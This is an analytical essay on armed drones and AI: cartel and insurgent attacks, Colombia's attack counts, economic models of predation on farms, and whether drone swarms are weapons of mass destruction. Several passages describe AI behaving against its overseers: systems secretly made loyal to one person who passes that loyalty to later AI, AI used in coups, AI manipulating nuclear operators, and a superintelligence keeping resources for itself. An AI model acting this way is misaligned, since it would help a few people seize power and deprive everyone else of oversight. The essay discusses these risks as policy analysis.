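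Attackers also appear to be moving to easier targets. Military and other protected sites made up 71% of the targets in the dataset's 2020 version, which had 440 incidents, and 58% in the full version. If the full version left the older incidents unchanged, protected sites made up about half of the targets in the newer ones.

### Islamic State and the Russian bases in Syria

Islamic State was the first group to use small drones heavily in a battle. In *Miniature Menace*, Braun quotes the American general Raymond Thomas on a day in early 2017 when 70 drones flew and the Iraqi advance "nearly came to a screeching halt". Up to 12 were overhead at once, and the troops had only small arms to shoot at them. Iraqi forces still took Mosul that July. The Soufan Center, a security research group, later judged that the drones had been far from the "game-changer" that headlines described.

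In January 2018, 13 drones attacked a Russian air base and naval base in Syria. The drones could only fly to fixed coordinates. Russia, which gave the only detailed account, said that it shot down seven, took electronic control of the other six and suffered no damage. Nobody claimed the attack. Islamic State was probably not responsible, because Russia said the drones came from an area held by other rebels. The attack showed that an armed group could launch a salvo over a long distance and, if Russia's account is accurate, that a well-defended base could stop one.

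### Mexican villages

Mexican cartels use drones mostly in rural areas where they are fighting for control. On 8 July 2026, cartel drones began bombing the farming settlements of Guajes de Ayala, in the state of Guerrero. About 70 women, children and old people hid in an abandoned clinic, according to ABC News' *Mexican village that warned of cartel offensive during World Cup* (2026). Residents had warned the police for weeks. The authorities denied the attacks even while residents were streaming video of them, which is a reason to distrust low official counts of such attacks.

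In the same month, about 70 families fled Cinco Llagas, in the mountains of northern Mexico, after drone bombings, according to Coria's *Ataques con drones bomba hacen huir a 70 familias en la Tarahumara* (2026). Fleeing does not always end the danger. People already displaced from the village of El Terrero reported another attack in October, according to La Verdad's *Desplazados de Guerrero denuncian ataque con drones* (2026). That attack also involved about 40 gunmen, so it is hard to know how much of the displacement the drones alone caused.

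One of the most recent cases concerns land directly. El Balcón is an *ejido*, a community that owns its land collectively, and lives largely from its forest. *Drone-bombing the biosphere* (Deslandes, 2026) reports that a cartel kidnapped eight of its members in September. Seven came home in October and one is still missing. In late November, drones dropped explosives around homes in the same mountains while a priest who had supported the families was visiting.

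Less evidence connects drones with extortion. Lime growers in Michoacán have paid gangs a fee on each kilogram for years, and in October 2025 gunmen killed Bernardo Bravo, a growers' leader who had spoken out against the fees. None of this required drones. Drones may strengthen the threat, because an orchard can't move and a guard at the gate can't protect it from above. But nobody seems to have published a count of payments made or farms abandoned specifically for fear of drones.

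### Colombia's disputed numbers

Colombia keeps better records, but the counts differ widely. UNMAS (2026), the UN's mine action service, says the defence ministry's figures cover only "effective" attacks. The Guardian compared these figures with ACLED's, which are lower. Counts for 2026 appear in the United Nations' *Attacks with Uncrewed Aircraft Systems (UAS) Carrying Explosive Devices in Colombia* (2026), ABC News' *Colombia races to counter a surge in drone bomb attacks* (2026) and Zócalo's *Aumentan ataques con drones bomba en Colombia, se registra uno diario* (2026).

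| Period | Attacks | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 38 | ACLED |
| 2024 | 61 | Defence ministry |
| 2025 | 149 | ACLED |
| 2025 | 333 | Defence ministry |
| January–May 2026 | 121 | United Nations |
| January–September 2026 | 323 | Ideas for Peace Foundation, in ABC News |
| January–November 2026 | 358 | Zócalo |

Sources that compare the same months of 2025 and 2026 report that attacks rose by 146% for January to May and 95% for January to September. Comparing the 333 attacks of 2025 with the 358 of 2026 could therefore give the false impression that the problem had levelled off. All the counts may be too low. Latin America Reports' *Drone attacks increasingly affect civilians in Colombia’s conflict* quotes a local leader as saying that official statistics probably miss drone fights between armed groups in the countryside.

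The 121 attacks from January to May killed 21 people and wounded 145, according to B.T.'s *Guerillaer i Colombia mere end fordobler droneangreb i 2026* (2026). Soldiers and police were the main targets, but a third of the victims were civilians. About 14 of the attacks (11.6%) targeted homes. In one incident listed by the United Nations (2026), a drone bomb hit a house and killed three people.

Drone attacks have also emptied hamlets in San Calixto, near the Venezuelan border, driving out about 200 families, or 600 people, according to the national ombudsman's office (Radio Santa Fe, *Defensoría urge acciones del Gobierno frente a la crisis humanitaria*, 2026). Neighbouring El Tarra had 1,447 displaced people by late October, but that figure includes people who fled gun battles and threats. Most of these families come from rural districts, so many have probably left crops and animals behind.

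*Drones armados y daño a civiles en Colombia* (González Perafán, 2026) argues that deaths and damage are a poor measure of the harm. An armed group can now watch and attack places where it has no fighters, and people who expect to be watched or attacked change how they travel, earn a living and use their land. This resembles the area denial along the Dnipro, but on a much smaller scale. Colombia had 358 attacks in 2026, about as many as the city of Kherson had in four days in March 2025.

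### Insurgents in the Sahel

*AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026) documents 245 drone incidents involving armed groups in the Sahel (the dry belt south of the Sahara) and neighbouring countries between September 2023 and July 2026. JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate, was responsible for the most. ACLED's narrower count includes at least 69 JNIM strikes since 2023 and around 20 by two Islamic State affiliates, according to Channel Africa's *Jihadist groups expand drone warfare across West Africa*. The increase in attacks is clearer than their total number. ADF Magazine, which the American military publishes, reported nearly 60 insurgent drone attacks across Africa in 2025, almost three times as many as in 2024.

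So far the groups have mostly attacked armies. Bases, outposts and other fixed positions account for 69% of the incidents. Lyammouri and Milnes expect the groups to use the same methods against mines, pipelines and transport, which can't be moved either. Their forecast is plausible because defences are weak. Counter-drone systems engaged the attackers in only ten of the 245 incidents.

The most ambitious attack came in March 2026, when the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a separatist group in northern Mali, sent about 25 drones against a military camp at Gao airport. A Russian air-defence system reportedly shot down 12, and satellite pictures taken the next day showed no major damage. The attack required 18 pilots. Lyammouri and Milnes estimate that preparing for it took about 8,600 hours of training and 180 practice drones. They derived those figures from Ukrainian training data and did not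 observe the FLA's training, so the true numbers could be very different.

### Ukraine's raid on Russian airbases

A small covert team can do far more damage than any of these groups has done. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked several Russian airbases with 117 small drones. Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated it hit about 20 and destroyed around ten. Even by the lower estimate, the drones destroyed bombers that Russia no longer makes, and they cost very little by comparison. However, aircraft parked in the open are unusually good targets, because few other things are so valuable and so fragile.

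The raid also depended on a state. A national intelligence service spent about a year and a half preparing it, with a government budget, a wartime drone industry, people inside Russia and detailed information about the aircraft. An insurgent group seldom has even two of these unless a government supplies them. In January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers in Jordan. Global ECCO's *Rogues with Robots* attributes the attack to Kataib Hezbollah, an Iraqi militia that Iran supports, and describes Iran as a particularly generous supplier of such groups. Weapons supplied by states may therefore matter more than what a group can build.

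### What holds armed groups back

Armed groups in the Sahel are limited mainly by a shortage of drones. Lyammouri and Milnes find that the groups have tried every advanced drone technique but use none at scale, because they have neither an industry nor a state sponsor. During a large offensive in April 2026, the FLA released footage of only four drone strikes in the town of Kidal.

Colombian armed groups are trying to make their own drones. In November 2026 police in the city of Pasto seized three 3D printers that they said had made drone frames, propellers and parts of explosive devices. Camilo Mendoza, a retired air force major, told the AP that a group needing 100 drones can now "put them into production". The group would still have to buy motors, battery cells and camera sensors, so his account is too simple. Capable AI could help the group adapt a design to whatever parts it can get,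 but the group could not build drones without motors.

Explosives are easier to find in a war zone or a mining district than in a peaceful city. AI can't supply explosives, but it might supply knowledge about them, so AI companies try to stop their models from helping with them. These safeguards are harder to maintain on models that anyone can download and alter.

Lack of skill is the limit that AI could ease most, and operators are already becoming more skilled. Lyammouri and Milnes classify about 71% of the operators in documented Sahel attacks as basic in 2024, and 43% in 2025. If software let one pilot handle ten drones, an attack the size of the one at Gao would need three pilots instead of 18. Better simulators could also replace some practice flights, but not all, and repeated test flights are hard to hide in a country with working police.

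Needing fewer people would also make a plot easier to keep secret. If each member has a 2% chance of giving the plan away, through carelessness or by informing, a plot with 50 members has a 64% chance of leaking, compared with 10% for a plot with five. For countries at peace, this could be the most dangerous effect of capable AI on armed groups. Police would have to rely more on noticing purchases than on informers.

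AI could help investigators trace drone parts, but policing also depends on officers responding. In Guajes de Ayala, residents had already told the police where the cartel's fighters were. The Mexican analyst David Saucedo told the AP that the government had moved soldiers and National Guard officers to the World Cup cities and left other regions unprotected. In Colombia, a $1.8 billion anti-drone programme never got beyond planning, and the new government called it unworkable.

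### Autonomy and the forecasts of 2017 and 2018

There is no well-documented case of an armed group using a drone that chose its own target. Reports of "swarms" are misleading. Lyammouri and Milnes use the word for the attack at Gao but acknowledge that it does not meet stricter definitions. The United Nations also lists a "swarm" attack in Colombia that used at least 15 drones at once and wounded two soldiers, but does not indicate that the drones coordinated.

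The FLA may have something more advanced. In its own footage, operators seem to adjust a lock on the target, which could be terminal guidance or careful aiming by hand. Lyammouri has also said that Sahel groups use AI tools that work offline, according to Dutch Caribbean News' *Are ‘low-cost, high-impact’ drones making Sahel fighters tougher to beat?*. The tool named there is a language model whose reported uses include training material and press releases. That may help a group recruit and teach pilots, but it is not evidence that software flies the drones.

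In September 2017 Christopher Wray, then FBI director, told the US Senate that he expected terrorist drone attacks in the United States "imminently". The same month, Plaw and Santoro (2017) warned in *Reaping the Whirlwind* that drones flown by armed groups had become a lethal threat. Two months later the film *Slaughterbots* depicted mass killing by tiny autonomous drones, and in 2018 Miles Brundage and colleagues warned in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* that AI could let a few people attack with many robots at once.

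Plaw and Santoro were right, and the number of groups involved has grown greatly. Wray seems to have been wrong about the timing and the place. No terrorist is known to have killed large numbers of people with drones in an American or European city. The deadliest attacks have been in countries at war. They include the strikes on Kalogi in Sudan and the October 2023 attack on a military graduation in Homs, Syria, which killed at least 89 people and for which nobody claimed responsibility. The predictions about autonomy have not come true for armed groups.

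This record is only modestly reassuring about the future. The 2018 forecasters expected AI to remove the need for skilled pilots, but it has hardly begun to do so for armed groups. Dass (2026), in *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism*, finds that lone attackers and small cells are increasingly trying to use commercial drones, although the drones' small payloads limit the harm. People acting alone have the most to gain from software that replaces a team, so the past eight years are a poor guide to what they could do with such software.

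## Force without soldiers, and the security of land and property

Rulers have always needed other people to do their fighting, and those people could refuse, desert or ask for something in return. If software replaced most of them, ordinary people could lose a source of bargaining power that may have helped protect their votes and property. Losing it would matter more with governments than with armed groups, because governments enforce nearly all legal titles to land.

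### Soldiers who can refuse

The economist Noah Smith gave an early popular version of this argument in *Drones will cause an upheaval of society* (2014). In his account, guns ended the Middle Ages because a farmer with two weeks' training could shoot a nobleman who had trained all his life. After that, winning wars meant motivating large numbers of ordinary people, and even Stalin and Mao needed popular support to keep power. He argued that once robot armies cost less than infantry, a few rich people could do what they liked to everyone else, whatever the public thought. He imagined the rich living behind gates while robots kept the poor off the farms and mines.

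The main change is that autonomous drones would turn money into force almost directly. A rich ruler could always buy a million rifles, but then had to find a million people to carry them, feed those people and keep them loyal. Half a billion dollars would buy a million small drones, and the ruler would not have to rely on soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd that included their relatives.

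Soldiers' refusals have sometimes decided who governs, but a refusal protects people only if the ruler can't find someone else to carry out the order. In August 1991, Soviet special forces would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. Two years earlier, a Chinese general had refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, but the government replaced him and other units opened fire.

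In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei similarly argues that modern dictatorships need people to carry out their orders, and that there are limits to how inhumane those people will be. His main fear about autonomous weapons is too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He worries about democracies too, because their safeguards against using the army at home assume that doing so takes many people. He suggests oversight by branches of government other than the executive. He also wants democracies to have these weapons, with limits, and his company has supplied AI to American defence agencies, so he is not a neutral judge of who should be armed.

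A drone army today would still need many people. If one technician could keep 100 drones charged and working, a million drones would need 10,000 technicians. That is far fewer people than an army of a million soldiers, but still enough to mutiny. The number would fall to a handful only if machines also did the maintenance, loading and transport, so automating that work matters as much as making the drones fly autonomously.

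In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could help a small group seize power. A leader could openly replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone could secretly make AI systems loyal to them, and those systems might pass that loyalty on to later systems they help develop. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is unusually good at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

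They recommend building AI that refuses to help with coups, checking it for hidden loyalties, and making sure that nobody controls enough military AI to seize power alone. A weapon that refused illegal orders would restore some of the protection that soldiers provide, and it might be more reliable than a frightened conscript. But anyone who could change its software could remove the refusal, so control over updates would become as important as command of the troops is now.

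### Mass armies and the vote

Smith's history is too simple, because guns coexisted with absolute monarchy for centuries. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage 2012; journal version 2014) gives the army sizes of 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. Louis XIV's army reached 362,000 men in the 1690s, almost 2% of the French population, and France held no national elections for almost another century. The revolutionary army of 1794 had about 732,000 men, or 2.7%. In the First World War the share passed 15%.

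Onorato and colleagues attribute the largest increase in army size to railways. Earlier armies took much of their food from the land they marched through, so an army of millions would soon have starved. Armies grew sharply after 1859, when railways first played a large part in a war, and shrank after 1970, as missiles made accurate long-range strikes possible. The French Revolution produced no comparable jump across the 13 countries they studied.

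This supports Smith's view that technology can change how many people a government needs, but it doesn't show that mass armies won people political rights. The study was about the size of armies and used democracy only as a control variable. Democracies did mobilise a larger share of their people, but that could be because rights made men more willing to fight. The evidence about missiles is weaker than the evidence about railways, because the link between missiles and smaller armies disappears if the two world wars are left out.

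*The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) tests this more directly. It covers 1,371 country-years in which some men still lacked the vote, and governments extended the vote to more men 47 times in that sample. The table gives the paper's estimates of the chance of an extension in any one year.

| | Peace | War |
|---|---|---|
| Without conscription | About 1.5% | About 1.5% |
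| With conscription | 2.3% | 11.9% |

At those rates, a country that fought for four years would have a 40% chance of at least one extension if it used conscription and a 6% chance if it did not. With only 47 extensions in total, the wartime figure must be based on few cases. But conscription had no effect on votes for women, whom states did not conscript in large numbers, so a general wave of reform is a less likely explanation for the result.

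Ingesson and colleagues also examined whether governments might have given men the vote in exchange for risking their lives, or because they feared a population with military training. If fear was the reason, its effect should have been strongest just after a war, when soldiers came home and could revolt, and it should have led to other democratic reforms too. They found no link between conscription and transitions to democracy, even after wars. They also found no link between conscription and coups, and conscripts have taken part in coups, as in Chile in 1973.

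The evidence therefore supports the idea that rulers bargain with citizens for military service more than Smith's idea that rulers fear an armed public. *War and endogenous democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni, 2008) offers a theory of this bargain. A mass army is useful only if conscripts fight hard, and they need an economic reason to do so. If they don't trust the government to reward them after the war, giving them the vote makes the promise of a reward believable. A government that fights with drones instead of conscripts doesn't need to make that promise.

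Political rights have so far outlasted mass armies. The United States ended its draft in 1973, and the number of democracies rose for about thirty years afterwards. But those governments still needed workers and taxpayers, and their smaller armies were still made up of people who could refuse orders. Capable AI could reduce the need for workers, taxpayers and soldiers all at once, which no country has experienced.

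States that depend on oil revenue are the nearest comparison, as Smith pointed out, because they can pay for police and soldiers without taxing their citizens much. Saudi Arabia fits his argument, but Norway had elections and independent courts long before it found oil, and kept both. Countries with strong institutions before they automate may likewise do better than countries that try to build them afterwards, though two examples are too few to establish this.

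### Who protects each kind of owner

A title to land is useful only if someone will help the owner when a stranger moves in. Small farmers in rich countries can turn to a land registry, a court and the police. Those in many poorer countries have no written title and depend on neighbours and village leaders. They also have some protection because most farmland produces little without people to work it.

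The Scottish Highlands show what can happen when people on the land lose both their military and their economic value. Clan chiefs had valued their tenants partly as fighting men. After the rising of 1745 failed, the British government broke the chiefs' private military power, and over the next century many landlords replaced tenants with sheep. Wool prices and the landlords' debts were also important causes. But some landlords promised land to families whose sons joined their regiments, which is close to the bargain Ingesson and colleagues found. These tenants did not own their farms. A farmer with a deed is safer, as long as a court will enforce it against powerful people.

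Homeowners rely on the same courts and police and are numerous enough to influence elections. In the United States, property taxes also provide most of local governments' tax revenue, so councils want homes to keep their value. A council that received nearly all its money from automated industry would have less reason to care about home values.

A homeowner could also lose a house without any violence. Suppose the land under it is worth $100,000 and is taxed at 1% of its value each year. If demand from data centres pushed that value to $2 million, the tax would rise from $1,000 to $20,000. The owner might not be able to afford to stay, though selling at the higher price is very different from having the house seized.

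Landlords already depend on force more than other owners do, since only a court and its officers can lawfully remove a tenant who won't pay or leave. Automated enforcement would make evictions cheaper, although tenants who lost their jobs to AI could afford less rent. After the Second World War, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan made landlords give up much of their land to the tenants who farmed it, partly to keep them from supporting communism. A government that didn't fear or need tenants would have less reason to redistribute land. Large landlords might therefore become more secure and their tenants less secure, unless the people who controlled the drones wanted the land themselves.

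Investors in mines, refineries and factories can't move their property either, but they often have some protection that farmers lack, because anyone who seizes a refinery needs people who know how to run it. When Iran nationalised its British-run oil industry in 1951, the British technicians left and a boycott closed most of its markets, so its exports almost stopped. Capable AI could do much of the technicians' work, though it could not end a boycott. AI might therefore make such property easier to seize even without drones.

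### When robbing farms pays

Economists often model robbery as a contest in which each side's spending on force determines who gets what. Suppose, as an invented example, that a hundred farms produce a total surplus of $50,000 a year, or $500 each, after the families have eaten and paid for seed and fuel. An armed group can control the district with eight hired fighters at $10,000 each, or with two operators at the same wage and $8,000 worth of drones.

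| | Hired fighters | Drones and two operators |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus taken | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Cost of control | $80,000 | $28,000 |
| Result for the group | Loses $30,000 | Gains $22,000 |

Predation becomes profitable once control costs less than $50,000, even though the farms are no richer than before. Cheaper force could therefore expose districts that used to be too poor to be worth robbing.

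So far nobody has resisted. Suppose the group spends A on force, the farmers together spend D on guarding, and the group takes the share of the surplus that matches its share of the total force:

Group's income = $50,000 × A / (A + D)

If the group must spend at least $28,000 to operate, the farmers can eliminate its profit by spending $22,000. The group then takes 28/50 of the surplus, or $28,000, which just covers its spending, and it would lose money by adding drones. The amount the farmers need to spend also depends on how much force their money buys compared with the group's.

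| A farmer's dollar buys | Guarding needed, per farm | Left to each farm |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much force as the group's | $440 | $60 |
| As much force | $220 | $280 |
| Twice as much force | $110 | $390 |

The farmers might benefit from knowing the ground, while the group would benefit from choosing when and where to attack. The farmers' ability to organise matters even more. A farmer who paid $220 while his neighbours paid nothing would save himself about four dollars a year, so nobody would start alone. The farmers need a cooperative, a village levy or a working government. A single owner of all hundred farms would not have this problem, because he would get the whole benefit of guarding them. Cheap drones could therefore push small farmers to sell to large estates or pay them for protection.

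Hired protection has its own dangers, because a guard who can keep a rival's drones off someone's land can also threaten that land with his own drones. In nineteenth-century Sicily, lemon growers paid guards to keep thieves out of their orchards, and protection became one of the Mafia's early businesses.

The group in the example would probably earn less than $22,000, because it needs the farmers to stay. If 45 of the hundred families left, the rest would produce $27,500, which is less than the drones and operators cost. The families who stayed would also work less if they kept none of the proceeds. If the surplus shrank in proportion to the share taken, the group would collect the most by taking half. The surplus would then fall to $25,000, and the group's $12,500 would not cover its costs.

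This is why robbers who plan to stay somewhere often leave their victims something, as the economist Mancur Olson argued in 1993. Gangs in Mexico, for example, charge lime growers by the kilogram, which still leaves the growers a reason to keep picking.

If the group drives everyone out, it gets the land but no harvest unless it hires labourers, who cost money and can also run away. The need for labour hardly restrained the attackers around Kherson, because they did not need the crops. Farm machines that worked without people would weaken this restraint elsewhere, since a group that could produce the whole $50,000 with robots would have no economic reason to leave the farmers anything. But the group would then be exposed to attack as the farmers had been, because a rival's cheap drones could destroy its machines in the open fields.

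### Courts, allies and cheap drones

Powerful people have their own reasons to protect property, but seizing it can still benefit them even when it badly damages the country. They own companies, buildings and debt that would lose much of their value if nobody trusted contracts, and a government that seizes farms will find it harder to borrow. Zimbabwe's government took most of the country's roughly 4,000 white-owned commercial farms after 2000. Farm output collapsed, and banks lost much of the land that had secured their loans. Yet the ruling party stayed in power and gave many of the farms to its supporters.

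Courts restrain a ruler only if officials carry out judgments against him. Someone who controlled a large automated force could ignore judges, so laws that divide control over that force would matter more to landowners than a better land registry. The timing of such laws may matter too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before AI advances very quickly. Farmers and workers would also get better terms by negotiating while governments still need them.

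Foreign allies can deter an invasion, but they seldom defend a citizen's house from his own government. Amodei similarly argues that even if several countries had equally powerful AI and none could conquer the others, each could still repress its own people. Foreign investors have more protection than local farmers because their home governments may retaliate on their behalf.

Cheap drones could also help weaker groups resist. A $500 drone that someone can learn to fly in weeks is more like the gun in Smith's story than his robot army, and rebels in Myanmar have used such drones against a military government with jets and artillery. Amodei expects this advantage to disappear because a country with powerful AI could build far better drones faster. He thinks only an opponent with comparable AI could keep up.

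Ukraine's success with interceptor drones doesn't show how a weaker side would do against an opponent with a great lead in AI, since Russia had no such lead. Weaker groups will probably do best while drones remain simple and their parts are easy to buy. If AI greatly speeds up manufacturing, factory owners will gain more.

Smart mines might help people who already hold land, because an attacker would have to clear every path while the defender would only have to leave the mines in place. A smart mine has sensors and a radio, and can tell some targets from others before it explodes. It stays on the ground, so it can wait for months on little power. It is also cheaper than a drone and harder to find.

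Smart mines would favour whoever held the land at the time, even if they might have stolen it. An armed group that had just driven out the farmers could use the mines to keep them from returning. Armies can also lay mines from a distance, so an attacker could put them on land it had never held. Smart mines would suit a border or the perimeter of a mining site better than a working farm, where one mistake could kill a child or a neighbour, and they would be of little use to a homeowner in a town.

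### Would property rights survive advanced AI?

Much of the recent debate about property and AI concerns shares in AI companies rather than farms or houses. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that money will remain useful because people in even a very rich economy have to decide who gets what. It also argues that talent is now hard to buy. AI that can do talented people's work would remove that difficulty and make owning capital matter more.

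Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, reach a similar conclusion about inequality. In the past, workers and capital needed each other, because a hammer is worth little without someone to use it. As the rich bought more hammers, each one earned less and wages rose. If machines could also replace the workers, this limit on inequality would disappear. Patel expects the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors to eventually own whole galaxies.

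Trammell and Patel's forecast assumes that somebody will still enforce those investors' claims. The technology analyst Ben Thompson questioned this in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, he finds it contradictory to assume that AI will dominate everything but property law will stay the same. In January 2026, Simon Lermen went further in *On Owning Galaxies*, blaming the idea that people will trade AI shares for galaxies on a "huge lack of imagination". He later added that a superintelligence that could keep the universe for itself would have little reason to give it to humans.

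The best defence of continuity is a comment on *On Owning Galaxies*, apparently by the writer Scott Alexander. He agrees that nobody keeps anything if AI pursues its own goals. But he argues that AI might instead follow its developer's published instructions, which include obeying the law, much as a good employee would. The officials and executives in charge would mostly be rich people who benefit from the present system, and there would be little time to replace it. A chief executive who wanted the AI to serve only him would have to get past his own safety staff, his shareholders and the government.

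Other commenters replied that a whole company could turn its AI against everyone else, which requires less secrecy than one man deceiving the company. One compared the officials who would control the AI to the barbarian lords who replaced Rome's old ruling families. Alexander answered that wealth could survive even so, though the richest investor would still rank below the few people who controlled the AI. This is less reassuring for a farmer than for an investor, since the new rulers might preserve the money and stock markets they used but still take a particular valley they wanted.

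In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi proposes giving AI systems property of their own. He argues that AI systems with something to lose would want to preserve the legal system. Each would hesitate to join in robbing humans, even if the robbery were easy, for fear of being robbed next. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he argues that AI systems that had come to rely on the property system would not kill people or steal from them, because doing so would undermine that system.

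The same reasoning applies to human elites with drone armies, but history gives reason to doubt it. Governments have often taken one group's property without making other owners feel unsafe. Between 1887 and 1934, Native Americans' land in the United States shrank from 138 million acres to 48 million, through forced sales, fraud and a law that broke up tribal holdings. White settlers' deeds in the same states remained secure, and many settlers bought the former Native American land. Fear restrains a seizure only if other owners think they could be next, so small farmers are safest when large owners hold their land under the same law and could lose it by the same precedent.

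## Weapons of mass destruction, deterrence and treaty talks

Since 2017, researchers have disagreed about whether swarms of armed drones are weapons of mass destruction, a category governments use for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Many governments want a treaty on autonomous weapons either way, but in November 2026 governments could not agree to negotiate one.

### *Slaughterbots* and its critics

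The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, made the film *Slaughterbots* with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and showed it to diplomats at the United Nations in Geneva in November 2017. In it, palm-sized drones use face recognition to hunt down and kill politicians and students, and nobody finds out who sent them.

Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, answered a month later in *Why You Shouldn't Fear "Slaughterbots"*. He accepted that engineers could build such a drone, but he thought the film's mass killings depended on four doubtful assumptions. Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied with *Why You Should Fear "Slaughterbots"* in January 2018.

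Scharre doubted that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction. Russell and his co-authors thought the original purpose mattered little, because nobody has to supervise each autonomous weapon. A few people could therefore launch as many as they could get, including any that a government had bought for ordinary military use. Events have partly supported both sides. Ukraine and Russia make small drones by the million, but mainly to use against each other's armies, and most still need a pilot.

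Scharre and Russell's group also disagreed about defences. Scharre expected governments to develop them once the threat appeared, while Russell's group said nobody had demonstrated one that worked against large numbers of small drones. Since then, a microwave weapon has brought down 61 drones in a trial, but its maker chose the conditions.

Scharre's other two doubts were about terrorists. He argued that governments keep most military weapons out of their hands, at least outside war zones, and that terrorists rarely manage large coordinated attacks. Russell's group replied that cheap weapons made in huge numbers tend to spread, and that autonomy would remove the need for a large team. Armed groups have mostly avoided government controls on weapons by buying civilian drones, but a large attack still takes many people. The attack on Gao airport in Mali took 18 pilots for about 25 drones.

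### How much harm is mass destruction?

In *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020), the weapons researcher Zachary Kallenborn argued that the term applies to drone swarms, but only those that are both armed and fully autonomous. He argued that such swarms, like traditional weapons of mass destruction, could cause harm on a massive scale and that their owners could not control them well enough to spare civilians.

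Definitions of weapons of mass destruction differ in how much harm a weapon must be able to cause. In 1948, a United Nations commission defined them as atomic, radioactive, chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon with comparable destructive effect. The definition in American criminal law is much broader and includes an ordinary bomb or grenade.

Casualty rates from Kherson allow a rough comparison between drones and the weapons on the 1948 list. In the spring of 2025, drones there killed or injured about one person for every 27 attacks, and in the wider area about one casualty in eleven died. At those rates, a million attacks would kill or injure about 37,000 people, of whom about 3,400 would die. The atomic bomb killed around 100,000 people in Hiroshima, and Iraq's chemical attack on the town of Halabja in 1988 killed up to 5,000. A million drone attacks would therefore be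 closer in deaths to a large chemical attack than to a nuclear one. The toll of a surprise attack could be much higher, because many pilots in Kherson were aiming at houses and cars, and residents had learned to hide.

If recognition software became very accurate, a swarm could spare bystanders and might no longer meet Kallenborn's definition of a weapon of mass destruction. But the same accuracy would make it better suited to the kind of killing in *Slaughterbots*, where the attacker has a list of names. A definition based on indiscriminate harm would therefore exclude targeted killing, the use that a persecuted minority has most reason to fear.

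### Choussat's argument

Choussat (2026), who studies military technology at the Center for AI Safety, renewed the argument in July in the online magazine AI Frontiers. He thinks that indiscriminate drone weapons already exist or are close, and that ethics and military priorities hold them back more than engineering does.

Choussat's central premise is that killing indiscriminately needs less autonomy than fighting a battle. On a battlefield, software has to tell friend from enemy and cope with camouflage and decoys. An attacker willing to kill anyone can skip most of that. This is convincing, and the "red zone" rule along the Dnipro is one example. Choussat describes the remaining work as mostly combining existing technologies, but that can take years. The smallest flying robots still last only minutes, and nobody has shown publicly that thousands of cheap drones can operate in a city without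 pilots.

He also argues that cities are hard to protect. A defender has to cover the whole city in advance because the attacker chooses where to go, and buildings block both the defender's view and some of its weapons. Ukraine's record against long-range drones shows that a city can stop most of an attack, but those drones are larger and easier to detect than the ones Choussat is worried about.

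Choussat concludes that weaker states may want swarms as a deterrent. The United States and China would probably have them first but gain little, since they already have nuclear weapons. A weaker state might see them as a way to threaten a stronger neighbour's cities without a nuclear programme. He argues that chemical weapons are too hard to spread over a city and biological ones endanger whoever releases them, while a swarm would stay where its owner sent it. He expects controls to fail because the parts are ordinary consumer goods.

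Some readers objected that anyone who only wants to kill civilians already has simpler and cheaper means. This is a good argument about terrorists, who have usually preferred simple methods. It is weaker against the deterrence argument, because a government that wants to deter an enemy needs to threaten a whole city and hopes never to carry out the threat.

Another objection was that a terrorist group would find it very hard to develop such a weapon in secret. It would need skilled engineers and repeated tests, and intelligence services are fairly good at catching large plots. A group that governs territory, as Hezbollah has, might manage it, but it would have more to lose from retaliation. The remaining danger is that armies will make such weapons in large numbers, and that some will leak to terrorists or a government will pass them on, as Iran has done with its drones.

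One more hopeful reply was that drones have been poor at conquering territory and good at making it dangerous to cross, which should help small countries defend themselves, as in Ukraine. But land defended this way may also be too dangerous for the people who live there to use.

A swarm would also make an unreliable deterrent, because it could lose its value without its owner knowing. A nuclear warhead from the 1980s still deters, whereas Ukraine's defences largely adapted to Russia's jet-powered drones within months. A government would have to reveal its drones to deter anyone, which would help its enemy prepare. Short-range drones would threaten only neighbours, unless the government found a way to bring them closer to distant targets.

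### Would nuclear deterrence still hold?

Nuclear weapons deter an attack if enough of them would survive to strike back. Small drones cannot reach a submarine at sea, but they can hit aircraft on the ground. Some of the bombers Ukraine hit with drones in June 2025 were part of Russia's nuclear forces.

Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, although seven months earlier it had changed its published doctrine to include a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones across its border among the conditions for nuclear use. Ukraine has kept launching large numbers of drones at Russia. Nuclear weapons may still deter an invasion of Russia, but they have not deterred a steady campaign in which no single attack is worth a nuclear war.

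Dario Amodei doubts that nuclear deterrence would hold against a country with much more powerful AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he suggests that such AI might find submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or hack the satellites that detect launches. He adds that it might help one country dominate another so gradually that there is never an obvious moment to retaliate. Whether AI could find submarines is uncertain, because it can analyse only what sensors pick up.

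An attacker would also need to be nearly perfect. Suppose a country keeps four missile submarines at sea and the attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each. The chance of destroying all four is 0.9⁴, or 66%, which leaves about a one-in-three chance of nuclear retaliation. Few leaders would accept that risk, though one who wrongly believed the system was perfect might attack.

### Blame and speed

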